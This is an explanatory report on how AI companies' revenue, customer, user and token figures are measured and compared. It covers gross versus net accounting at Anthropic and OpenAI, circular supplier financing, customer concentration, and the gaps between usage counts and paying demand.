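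More sources support the accounting explanation, and the amount is plausible. In the spring, a source told Semafor that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run-rate. If OpenAI receives 20 cents of each dollar of cloud sales, that implies up to $10 billion a year of those sales. A difference of $20 billion implies $25 billion of cloud sales, or $20 billion if OpenAI received none of the money. Cloud sales would have had to at least double in about six months, but OpenAI's run-rate also doubled, from $25 billion in February.

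If the $70 billion did include Azure sales, it is an odd measure of OpenAI's revenue, because OpenAI no longer received any part of those sales. They would still be evidence of demand for its models.

With that reservation, the figures for the end of September give three quite different comparisons:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own | $71 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion |
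| Cloud sales gross for both | $71 billion | $68–70 billion | $1–3 billion |
| Cloud sales net for both | $64–67 billion | $50 billion | $14–17 billion |

Restating Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method closes only a small part of the gap between the firms, but restating OpenAI's by Anthropic's method closes almost all of it. Axios's conclusion in early September that accounting could explain only a small part of the gap therefore holds only for the first comparison. Gross figures better show how much customers spend on each firm's models, and net figures better show how much money each firm has to work with. OpenAI may have less to work with than its $50 billion, because if it still owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue under the revised agreement, it keeps about $40 billion.

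### How investors reacted

Shares in companies that supply AI developers fell on 8 October, the day of the Financial Times report. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, lost 8%, Oracle 5.5%, Intel 5.3% and Nvidia 2.9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August.

OpenAI was not the only cause. The market had opened lower before the report appeared, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026) also attributed the decline to oil, which rose about 4% to $104 a barrel. But an oil shock doesn't easily explain why AI suppliers fell so much while the Dow Jones index of large companies rose 0.1%, a gain reported in 凤凰网's *AI股集体下跌，纳指跌1.25%；油价和收益率施压* (2026). Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported that futures on US technology shares recovered the next day.

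This reaction was partly reasonable, even though OpenAI had lost no customers between the two reports. Oracle has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, and OpenAI has to pay for them out of the money it receives, however much its partners' customers spend. Investors who had taken $70 billion as OpenAI's own income had also misjudged its price. At the $852 billion valuation that Patience gives for OpenAI in the spring, investors were paying 12 times the higher figure but 17 times the lower one.

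### Groupon's restatement in 2011

Groupon, which sells discount vouchers for local businesses, had a similar problem when it prepared to go public. A customer might pay Groupon $50 for a meal worth $100, and Groupon would pass about $25 to the restaurant. In its June 2011 prospectus, Groupon counted the whole $50 as revenue and reported $713.4 million for 2010. After questions from the SEC, it restated its revenue that September to exclude the merchants' share, and 2010 revenue fell to $312.9 million.

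The change left Groupon's 2010 operating loss at $420.3 million but increased the loss as a share of revenue from 59% to 134%. The company still listed its shares in November 2011.

Groupon's later accounts also show how a changing sales mix can distort growth. The company began selling goods as the principal, so it recorded their full price as revenue. Revenue from those goods rose from about $21 million in 2011 to $455 million in 2012. Total revenue grew by 45% in 2012, but other revenue, including vouchers, grew by only 18%.

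Groupon is only partly comparable to Anthropic. Restaurants cooked the meals that Groupon sold, so Groupon was more like a cloud company reselling someone else's model. A developer that built the model has a better claim to be the principal. The choice also matters much less for Anthropic, since net reporting cut Groupon's 2010 revenue by 56% and would cut Anthropic's by a tenth at most.

### Counting one payment several times

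Even if every firm used the same method, adding their revenues together would overstate what end customers spend on AI. Suppose an employer pays $100 for a coding assistant. The firm that makes the assistant pays a model developer $60 for tokens, and the developer pays a cloud company $35 for the computing. The three firms' revenues add up to $195, although the employer spent $100.

| | Revenue | Paid to the next firm | Kept |
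|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $35 | $25 |
| Cloud company | $35 | $0 | $35 |
| Total | $195 | | $100 |

All three firms have reported correctly, because each is the principal in the sale to its own customer. But their combined revenue is $195, although the employer paid only $100. If the application firm buys its tokens through the cloud company, which keeps $10 as commission, the total rises to $205. Including the chipmaker that supplies the cloud company would raise it further. When statisticians calculate a country's output, they avoid this double counting by including only what each firm adds, which corresponds to the last column.

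Cursor and Cognition, which sell coding tools, are large customers of Anthropic, according to the report that Parekh quotes, and Microsoft was on course to spend $500 million a year with Anthropic, partly for its GitHub Copilot assistant. Part of what a customer pays for Copilot can therefore count as revenue for both Microsoft and Anthropic.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the generative AI industry's revenue, with such duplicates removed, was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The paper doesn't give the total before duplicates were removed, so the estimate doesn't show how large the double counting is. The paper also adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's run-rates to reach $105 billion in August. That sum avoids most double counting because neither firm is a big customer of the other, but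 it combines Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's partly net one.

Double counting makes it harder to judge how durable demand is, as well as how large. If the employer in the example cancels its $100 coding assistant, $195 of reported revenue disappears. When an application firm, a developer and a cloud company all announce strong growth in the same quarter, they may all be counting purchases by the same customers.

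## How much of the revenue comes from investors, suppliers or a few large customers?

AI developers pay for some of their computing with money invested by the companies that supply it. Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026), and all four also provide it with computing or chips. Critics call such deals circular and argue that they make demand look stronger than it is. The criticism has merit, but it applies more to the suppliers' revenue than to the developers'.

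### Following the money around a circular deal

Suppose a chipmaker pays $100 million for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends it all on renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company then spends $70 million on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $20 million to make.

| | Revenue | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud company | $100 million | +$30 million |
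| Chipmaker | $70 million | −$50 million |

The chipmaker reports a gross profit of $50 million on the chips, although it has $50 million less cash than before. It can report a profit because its accounts record the $100 million it paid for the shares as an asset rather than a cost. If the developer fails, the chipmaker will have to write off the shares, but the chip sales will remain in its past revenue.

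Money an AI developer raises by selling shares is not revenue, so circular financing is mainly a reason to doubt the revenue of suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle.

A chipmaker's investment can still raise a developer's revenue indirectly, by letting the developer charge less than its costs. If the developer uses $100 million of computing bought with the investment to serve customers who pay $60 million, the investment has in effect covered the other $40 million.

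A supplier's profit can also rise because its stake in an AI company gains value, though that gain is neither revenue nor cash. Rijo reports that in one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from such a gain on its investment in Anthropic than it earned from advertising.

### Investors as customers, cloud credits and venture capital

Some investors also buy the developer's product, and those purchases count as revenue. Salesforce, which makes business software, has a stake of roughly $5 billion in Anthropic, and companies that use Salesforce's products may be relying on Claude without realising it, according to the software firm Rework. Such purchases are good evidence of demand if the investor would have made them without owning a stake.

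Microsoft seems to have been a customer of Anthropic before it became an investor. Its subsidiary GitHub added Claude to the Copilot coding assistant in 2024 (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*), and Microsoft announced its investment in Anthropic in November 2025.

Revenue from cloud credits is weaker evidence of lasting demand. Cloud companies give start-ups free credits, hoping they will become paying customers, and since April 2024 Amazon has let start-ups spend them on outside models, including Claude. If Amazon still pays Anthropic for that use, Anthropic records revenue from a user who has paid nothing. The start-up doesn't have to decide whether the model is worth its price until the credits run out. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic seems to have published how much of Claude's revenue comes from credits.

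Suppliers can also invest by providing credits for their own services instead of cash. Semafor reported in 2023 that a significant portion of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took the form of cloud computing.

AI start-ups that buy model access with venture capital are a different case, because their investors usually have nothing to sell to the developer. A start-up might charge each user $20 a month for a writing tool and pay a developer $30 for the tokens that user consumes, with venture capital covering the other $10. If the venture capital ran out, the start-up would have to charge at least $30, and for each user who refused to pay that, the developer would lose the full $30 rather than just the $10 that investors had covered.

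Start-ups like this can also become the developer's rivals or find cheaper suppliers. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* gives two examples. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. Spellbook, a contract-review start-up, reportedly moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

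### What suppliers announced and what they paid

Headlines about circular deals usually give the largest possible sum. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis) says the press reported $600 billion of financing between the two companies in July, but the contract they signed in August was a $105 billion guarantee, under which the guarantor pays only if the borrower doesn't.

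Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, according to *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026). Augment reports that Amazon may invest up to $20 billion more and that Anthropic has agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Baker also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested $10 billion in Anthropic in 2026. Alphabet has pledged up to $40 billion if Anthropic meets performance milestones, according to the news site Catenaa.

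| Supplier and developer | Largest sum announced | Paid or agreed | What the developer is to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $100 billion investment | $30 billion investment agreed; $105 billion guarantee signed | Nvidia chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion investment | $11.6 billion paid by September 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion investment | $15 billion agreed; the rest conditional | $138 billion of cloud services |
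| Amazon and Anthropic | $33 billion investment | $13 billion paid | Over $100 billion of cloud services |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | $40 billion investment | $10 billion paid in 2026 | At least $121 billion of cloud services |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | $15 billion investment | Part paid in February 2026 | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | $42 billion loan | Loan agreed | Leases of Broadcom's chips |

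Amazon and Alphabet had therefore paid Anthropic about $23 billion of a possible $73 billion, not counting Alphabet's smaller early investments. Some of this money appeared in the news twice, because Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The table excludes Oracle because it supplies OpenAI but is not one of its main investors. Oracle buys Nvidia's chips to fulfil a contract with OpenAI that the press valued at $300 billion. It is therefore in the same position as the cloud company in the earlier example.

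Broadcom's loan to Anthropic is the clearest case of a supplier financing its own sales. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on KSL, says Broadcom stands out among Anthropic's partners. Anthropic warns that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. PitchBook's Rolfes expects more such arrangements. He told Morningstar, in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, that cloud companies were "essentially financing their customer".

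Anthropic has a class of shares, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These shares generally carry no votes, which limits the partners' formal power over what Anthropic buys.

### Would customers' payments be enough?

Suppliers have long financed their customers, often for good reason. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier may understand a young customer's prospects better than a bank, and it can often take the equipment back. Even Baker, a critic of the AI deals, sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer.

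A chip shortage strengthens this defence. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, financing a customer affects who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. But this holds only while the shortage lasts. It also assumes that the other buyers have independent reasons to want chips, and some of them are building data centres for the same few developers.

If the purchases could not continue without the financing deals, the revenue is less likely to last. TradeIdea's *The AI Boom Is Financing Its Own Demand* (2026) proposes a good test of whether the financed firm can eventually pay for its infrastructure with money from independent customers. Anthropic and OpenAI currently perform very differently on this test.

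Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, so its customers paid about $1.18 for every dollar of its adjusted costs. OpenAI's margin was −109%, so its customers paid about 48 cents. The two firms may adjust their figures differently (Anthropic excludes share-based pay and some charitable donations), but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI needs outside money for more than half of its costs, which means much of what Oracle and Nvidia earn from it is not yet durable.

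Baker argues that a large part of the money Anthropic spends with Amazon and Alphabet comes from those two companies, either directly or because their backing encouraged other investors. This was plausible in 2025, when Anthropic's operating loss of over $8 billion was larger than its revenue. It is harder to defend for 2026, when Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months, according to Sacra. Rijo reports that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion. It had therefore used less than $10 billion of outside money, compared with $21.3 billion of revenue recorded since 2023.

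However, most of the investors' money has yet to be spent. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its computing commitments in the year from October 2026, not far below its October revenue run-rate of $81 billion. If its growth stalls, Baker's description could become accurate again.

Nvidia may soon provide a test of whether demand for its chips depends on its customer financing. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who built up that financing, left suddenly in November 2026. Baker expects demand to fall sharply if his successor is less willing to fund the buyers. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, considers what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's financing collapsed. If Nvidia cut back its financing and its sales held up, that would be much better evidence of independent demand than any of its sales figures so far.

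### Lucent's loans and the telecom swaps

Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to its customers during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. By late 2000 it had promised them up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about 24% of its annual sales of $33.8 billion. Lucent had agreed to lend one of these customers, a young wireless carrier called WinStar, up to $2 billion for equipment and construction. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's annual sales fell to $21.3 billion that year and $12.3 billion the next. Failed borrowers account for only part of the fall, because solvent carriers also stopped buying.

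Nvidia's exposure is larger than Lucent's was, even relative to its sales. Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. With the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI, the total is $204 billion, or about 53% of Nvidia's annualized revenue at the time. The comparison is rough because the value of the stakes includes gains on shares that Nvidia bought cheaply, and losing those gains would not cost it any cash.

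The AI case differs from Lucent's in several ways. Many of Lucent's borrowers were building networks for customers they didn't yet have, and much of the fibre-optic cable laid in those years carried no traffic. Anthropic, by contrast, was short of computing capacity in 2026 and paid extra to get more. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was, so it can absorb larger losses. Most of the money suppliers have put into AI developers bought shares, so the developers don't have to repay it, though Broadcom's loan and Nvidia's guarantee are closer to what Lucent did.

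The AI deals are riskier because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas unused fibre could stay usable in the ground for years until demand arrived.

Telecom companies also swapped network capacity with each other around 2000. If two carriers each sold the other $100 million of capacity, each would record $100 million of revenue at once and spread the cost of what it had bought over many years. Both would appear to grow, although neither had gained any cash or new users. Qwest, one of the largest American carriers, said in 2002 that it would remove $950 million of revenue from such swaps from its accounts. Global Crossing, which had also swapped capacity on a large scale, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12.4 billion.

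Microsoft and Anthropic buy from each other too, but their purchases don't much resemble these swaps. Microsoft was on course to spend $500 million a year on Claude, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so the two amounts don't cancel out. Carriers in the swaps often had no use for the capacity they received, whereas Microsoft needs Claude for products it sells and Anthropic needs computing to serve its customers.

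### Dependence on a few customers

Revenue from independent customers can still be fragile if there are very few of them. The computing provider CoreWeave disclosed in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft provided 62% of its $1.9 billion revenue in 2024, up from 35% the year before. Microsoft and the next-largest customer together provided 77%. CoreWeave could therefore have lost more than half its revenue if Microsoft had stopped buying, even if overall demand for AI had stayed high.

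US accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, though not necessarily its name. Anthropic had two such customers in 2025, each providing 12%, according to 程, who relays Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. That comes to about $550 million each. Some investors have guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, only Cursor was a venture-funded start-up, and it had substantial revenue of its own. Both products offer rival models, so their users can switch away from Claude without cancelling anything.

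Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. According to Sacra, no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the top five provided about 25%, or $8.3 billion. The largest customer must have paid between roughly $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

In the third quarter, the top five customers provided 21% of revenue. The two percentages imply that their share was about 29% in the first half of the year. If it was the same in both of those quarters, the top five's spending rose by only about 6% from the second quarter to the third, while all other customers' spending rose by more than 60%. The published percentages are rounded, so the 6% could be off by several points, but the top five's spending clearly grew much more slowly than the rest.

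SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) found a similar pattern in data from Ramp, which tracks transactions at more than 85,000 American businesses. In that sample, spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July. These are probably not Anthropic's top five customers, so the two sets of figures are separate signs that heavy users were levelling off. They may have found cheaper ways to do the same work, or already automated what they could. Either way, Anthropic's growth in the third quarter came mostly from a broader group of customers, which makes its revenue less fragile.

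The 10% rule doesn't capture Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies, because Anthropic treats them as distributors rather than customers. The share of its revenue that passes through them rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. Google and Amazon also sell their own models, and they could promote those instead or demand a larger commission. They could not simply take the revenue away, though, since the end customers chose Claude themselves.

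OpenAI has not published comparable figures. About half of its revenue comes from consumers, so it probably depends less on any single buyer, though a few large accounts could still make up most of its business sales.

### What Anthropic's customer counts reveal

Anthropic also breaks down its more than 11,900 customers above $100,000 a year. By September 2026, more than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million, as Rijo reports. These sound like large numbers, but the revenue they guarantee is small. It can be calculated by assuming that every customer only just reached its threshold:

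| Revenue from each customer over the year | Customers | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 250 | $2.5 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 | $1.65 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| Total | 11,900 | $5.15 billion |

The minimum is only 15% of Anthropic's revenue of about $35.3 billion over those twelve months. Sacra puts the actual total at $26.1 billion, or 74%. That total can't be worked out from the counts, which are equally consistent with $10 billion or $30 billion.

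Even with the real total, the counts don't show how concentrated the spending was. From the counts alone, the 250 largest customers could have paid anywhere from $2.5 billion to about $23.5 billion of the $26.1 billion. A separate disclosure shows that the top five paid some $8.3 billion in nine months. The other 245 paid at least $10 million each over the year, so the 250 together must have paid at least $10.8 billion. Their share of revenue could therefore be anywhere from about 41% to 90%.

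The number of $100,000 customers grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. That growth includes both new customers and existing ones whose spending rose past $100,000. The counts cover spending over the past twelve months, so they can also include customers who have already left. A company that spent $150,000 on Claude in January 2026 and left in February would still be among the 11,900 in September.

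Anthropic's prospectus compares spending by individual users of Claude Enterprise, according to 极客公园. In the third quarter of 2026, users who didn't use the coding agent Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This comparison is widely repeated as a claim about customer companies, that Anthropic's top enterprise customers spend 20 times as much as others. The summary above 极客公园's article also leaves out the "top 5%" and attributes the twentyfold spending to Claude Code users in general.

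The comparison shows how different two customers in the same count can be, though it doesn't measure how much revenue comes from the top 5% of companies. At those rates, a company could reach $100,000 a year with six heavy users of Claude Code or with more than 110 office workers who never use it. The company with six programmers would fall below $100,000 if one of them switched to another tool.

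## What do counts of users, subscribers and tokens show?

Anthropic's customer thresholds refer to money, but most other counts that AI companies publish are of people, accounts or tokens, many of which bring in no revenue.

### Seven ways to count the same product

Suppose 100 million people have signed up for an AI app. Ten million use it every day, 10 million once a week and 20 million once a month, while the other 60 million have stopped using it. Two million individuals pay for a subscription. Employers have bought another million seats, and their staff use 300,000 of them in a typical week.

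| Count | What it includes | Example app |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | Every account that someone has opened and not deleted | 100 million |
| Monthly active users | Accounts that someone used at least once in a month | 40 million |
| Weekly active users | Accounts that someone used at least once in a week | 25 million |
| Daily active users | Accounts that someone used on a given day | 12 million |
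| Paid subscribers | Individuals with a paid plan, whether or not they use it | 2 million |
| Licensed seats | Places that organisations have bought for their staff, whether or not the staff use them | 1 million |
| Active seats | Licensed seats that someone used in a stated period, here a week | 300,000 |

The weekly figure is 25 million rather than 20 million because about a quarter of the once-a-month users open the app in any given week.

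The paying share depends on which count is the denominator. The 3 million subscriptions and seats equal 3% of registered accounts, 7.5% of monthly users, 12% of weekly users or 25% of daily users. These percentages are approximate, because some people with a paid plan or seat didn't use the app in the period and so aren't counted as active users.

"Active" can also require very little use. A footnote in Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) defines an AI agent as active if, within 28 days, someone used it on one day or it completed one run by itself. An agent that ran once therefore adds as much to the total as one that works all day.

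### ChatGPT's weekly users and Gemini's monthly users

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods.

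Anyone who uses an app in a given week has also used it that month, so ChatGPT must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, and Gemini, with 1 billion monthly users, can have at most 1 billion weekly ones. The example app has 1.6 monthly users for every weekly user. If Gemini had the same ratio, it would have about 620 million weekly users, roughly half of ChatGPT's weekly total. Gemini's real ratio could be quite different, and Google hasn't released the weekly figure needed to calculate it.

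Both totals are also lower bounds. Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July and more than 1 billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026), so a figure of "more than 1 billion" in October doesn't show whether the app had grown since August. OpenAI was still reporting 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in December. ChatGPT had added about 43 million weekly users a month between February and September, and two more months at that pace would have added fewer than 100 million. If OpenAI rounds down to the nearest hundred million, it could have reported 1.2 billion both times whether or not ChatGPT was growing.

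OpenAI doesn't always state the period its user counts cover. In August it wrote that "our models now reach more than one billion active users" (quoted by CTV News). That figure might include people who use OpenAI's models inside other companies' products. OpenAI's conference summary, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), refers only to 1.2 billion users in total.

### What raises a count without raising demand equally

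A free tier is the simplest way to raise a user count, since people will use a free product that they wouldn't buy. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers in early 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Reports Copilot Usage Jump and 15 Million Paid Seats*. In July, Microsoft told investors that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users. Unless paid subscriptions grew enormously in those months, most of the 50 million pay nothing.

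Adding AI to a product by default puts it in front of people who came for something else. AI Mode, a feature of Google Search, had over 1 billion monthly users in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Microsoft has built Copilot into Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and the Windows taskbar, according to Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (2026). In October 2025, Microsoft reported 900 million monthly users of AI across its products but only 150 million for its Copilots, according to CIO Dive. The 150 million combined several products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Security Copilot. Microsoft still gave no sales figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

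Bundling raises the number of paying customers as well as the number of users. In early 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's competition regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft hadn't properly told roughly 2.7 million subscribers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Subscribers who didn't know about the cheaper plan were paying for Copilot without having chosen it.

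AI companies have also given away paid plans on a large scale, particularly in India. In July 2025 the phone company Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search engine. In October Google and Jio, a rival phone company, began offering Jio customers 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, starting with younger customers. In November OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. It had also given American and Canadian college students about two free months of ChatGPT Plus in spring 2025. The first of the free ChatGPT years in India ended in November 2026, so the number of people who go on to pay should soon be a good measure of the giveaway's value.

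One person can also be counted several times, for example with a personal account, a work account and a spare account for when the free messages run out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveys US workers on who pays for their AI tools and has a separate category for cases where both the worker and the employer pay. Conversely, a family that shares one login is counted as one user. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published an estimate of how many people its accounts represent.

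### Microsoft 365 Copilot's paid and unused seats

The best-documented case of employers buying seats that staff don't use is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies add to their office software. Paid seats rose from 15 million in early 2026 to 20 million in the spring, and Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that they had passed 30 million. The company gave no new total in October. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, calculated that the July figure was about 7% of the more than 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 customers. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, reports that this base has since grown to 470 million seats.

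Thirty million seats at the list price of $30 a month would bring in $10.8 billion a year. But Foley reports that many customers get discounts of 20% to 40%, and if everyone got 40% off, the total would be $6.5 billion. Small businesses can pay even less. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* lists one office package at $14 a month without Copilot and $23.50 with it, a difference of $9.50. Large companies can buy Copilot as part of a $99 bundle called E7, which also includes security software and tools for managing agents. A company that bought E7 mainly for the security software would still add to the number of Copilot seats.

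It is much less clear how many people use their seats. Digital Trends cites unnamed "enterprise surveys" in which only 20% to 30% of licensed seats were in use each week. That would have been 4 to 6 million people when Microsoft had 20 million seats. Microsoft told investors that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but didn't define engagement. If it meant the share of seats in use, its claim would be hard to reconcile with the surveys, because most office workers open their email every day. It may instead have meant how much people who use Copilot do with it.

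Microsoft also reported that customers were reaching "high usage" within days of deployment instead of months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active each month. A customer can meet that definition even if few of its employees use Copilot in a given week. Suppose a company has 1,000 seats and 850 employees each open Copilot on only one day a month. The company has high usage, but only about 200 people, or 20%, use Copilot in an average week.

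Use has probably grown since those surveys. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Copilot's daily users rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026 and more than fivefold in a year. But Microsoft gave no starting number, and because it was merging the business and consumer versions of Copilot, the increase may include people without a paid seat.

Unused seats still bring in revenue until the contract ends, but the customer's finance department is likely to cut them first at renewal.

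### How many ChatGPT users pay, and how much

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. In February it had reported more than 50 million. Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that the February figure covered only consumer plans, while the December figure also includes business plans, so the two figures don't show that subscriptions doubled.

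OpenAI hasn't said how ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers divide between individuals and businesses, or whether they include education accounts (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If all 100 million were consumer subscriptions, the number of consumer subscriptions would have grown by 100% since February, and the share of weekly users with one would have risen from 5.6% to 8.3%. If 20 million were business seats, consumer subscriptions would have grown by 60%, and the share would have risen to 6.7%.

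OpenAI's run-rate revenue of about $50 billion averages only $42 a year per weekly user, or $3.50 a month. Consumers account for about half of that, or $1.75 a month.

The average paying consumer must spend much more than that. Half of the run-rate is $25 billion, and subtracting $3 billion for advertising leaves about $22 billion. If between 50 million and 100 million of the subscribers are consumers, they pay an average of $18 to $37 a month. OpenAI could narrow that range by publishing how many subscribers have consumer plans.

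IT之家 reported that OpenAI had 2.5 million business customers in September. The other $25 billion averages $10,000 a year per customer, though large accounts probably pull that figure up.

### Why tokens can grow faster than revenue

A token total includes everything the models process, no matter who pays for it or whether anyone reads the result. Google's API traffic rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, Rijo reports. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion a minute in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and later more than 15 billion, according to the company.

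These totals are hard to convert into revenue because the result depends on the price per token. At 10 cents per million tokens, 32 billion tokens a minute would bring in $1.7 billion a year. At $5 per million, Claude Opus 5's list price for incoming text, they would bring in $84 billion. Microsoft told investors that the number of customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year on Foundry, its AI platform, had quadrupled from a year earlier. At $1 per million, a trillion tokens costs only $1 million.

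Several changes in the technology raise token use even if customers ask for nothing more:

- **Longer reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the answer takes 300 tokens and the reasoning takes 2,700, the model produces ten times as many tokens for the same question.
- **Agents.** An agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually rereads everything so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a job of 20 steps involves reading 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420,000 tokens. A job of 40 steps involves 1.64 million, almost four times as many. Developers often charge less for rereading, so agents also tend to lower the average price per token.
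- **Automatic features.** Software can summarise every email or search page, including those that nobody opens.

A small group of heavy users can account for much of the traffic. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for agents, had 35 million weekly users in September, about 3% of ChatGPT's total.

Some token use is wasteful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", which Millward explains as maximising token use at the expense of performance. A better product can even reduce token use. Microsoft says one of its coding models gets more of its suggestions accepted while using 10% fewer tokens in the median case.

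Falling prices widen the gap between growth in token use and growth in revenue. If a developer's customers use ten times as many tokens as a year ago, and the price per token has fallen by 80%, revenue from those tokens has only doubled.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | × 10 |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 | −80% |
| Revenue | $5 million | $10 million | × 2 |

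Revenue is the number of tokens sold times the price per token, so a tenfold rise in tokens with an 80% fall in price doubles revenue (10 × 0.2 = 2). If the price had fallen by 90%, revenue would not have grown.

The doubled revenue could reflect two different kinds of demand. If customers gave the model ten times as many jobs of the same size, each job costs a fifth of what it did, and they have found many new uses at the lower price. If they gave it the same number of jobs and each used ten times as many tokens, each job costs twice as much. They might accept that if the results are much better, but they have a good reason to look for a cheaper model.

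### Checking the companies' counts from outside

Outsiders can estimate use in three main ways, none of which measures revenue.

| Method | What it measures | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | Visits to a site, usually estimated from a sample of browsers | Misses apps and APIs; one person can make many visits; software agents can inflate the total |
| App data | Use of an app, usually estimated from a sample of phones | Misses desktop use and AI inside other products; the sample may not resemble all users |
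| Representative surveys | People's own reports of what they use and how often | People misremember, or don't know that a feature uses AI; most surveys cover one country |

The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini looks far wider in app data than in the headline counts. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 440 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 6 million for Copilot (UC Today, *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption*).

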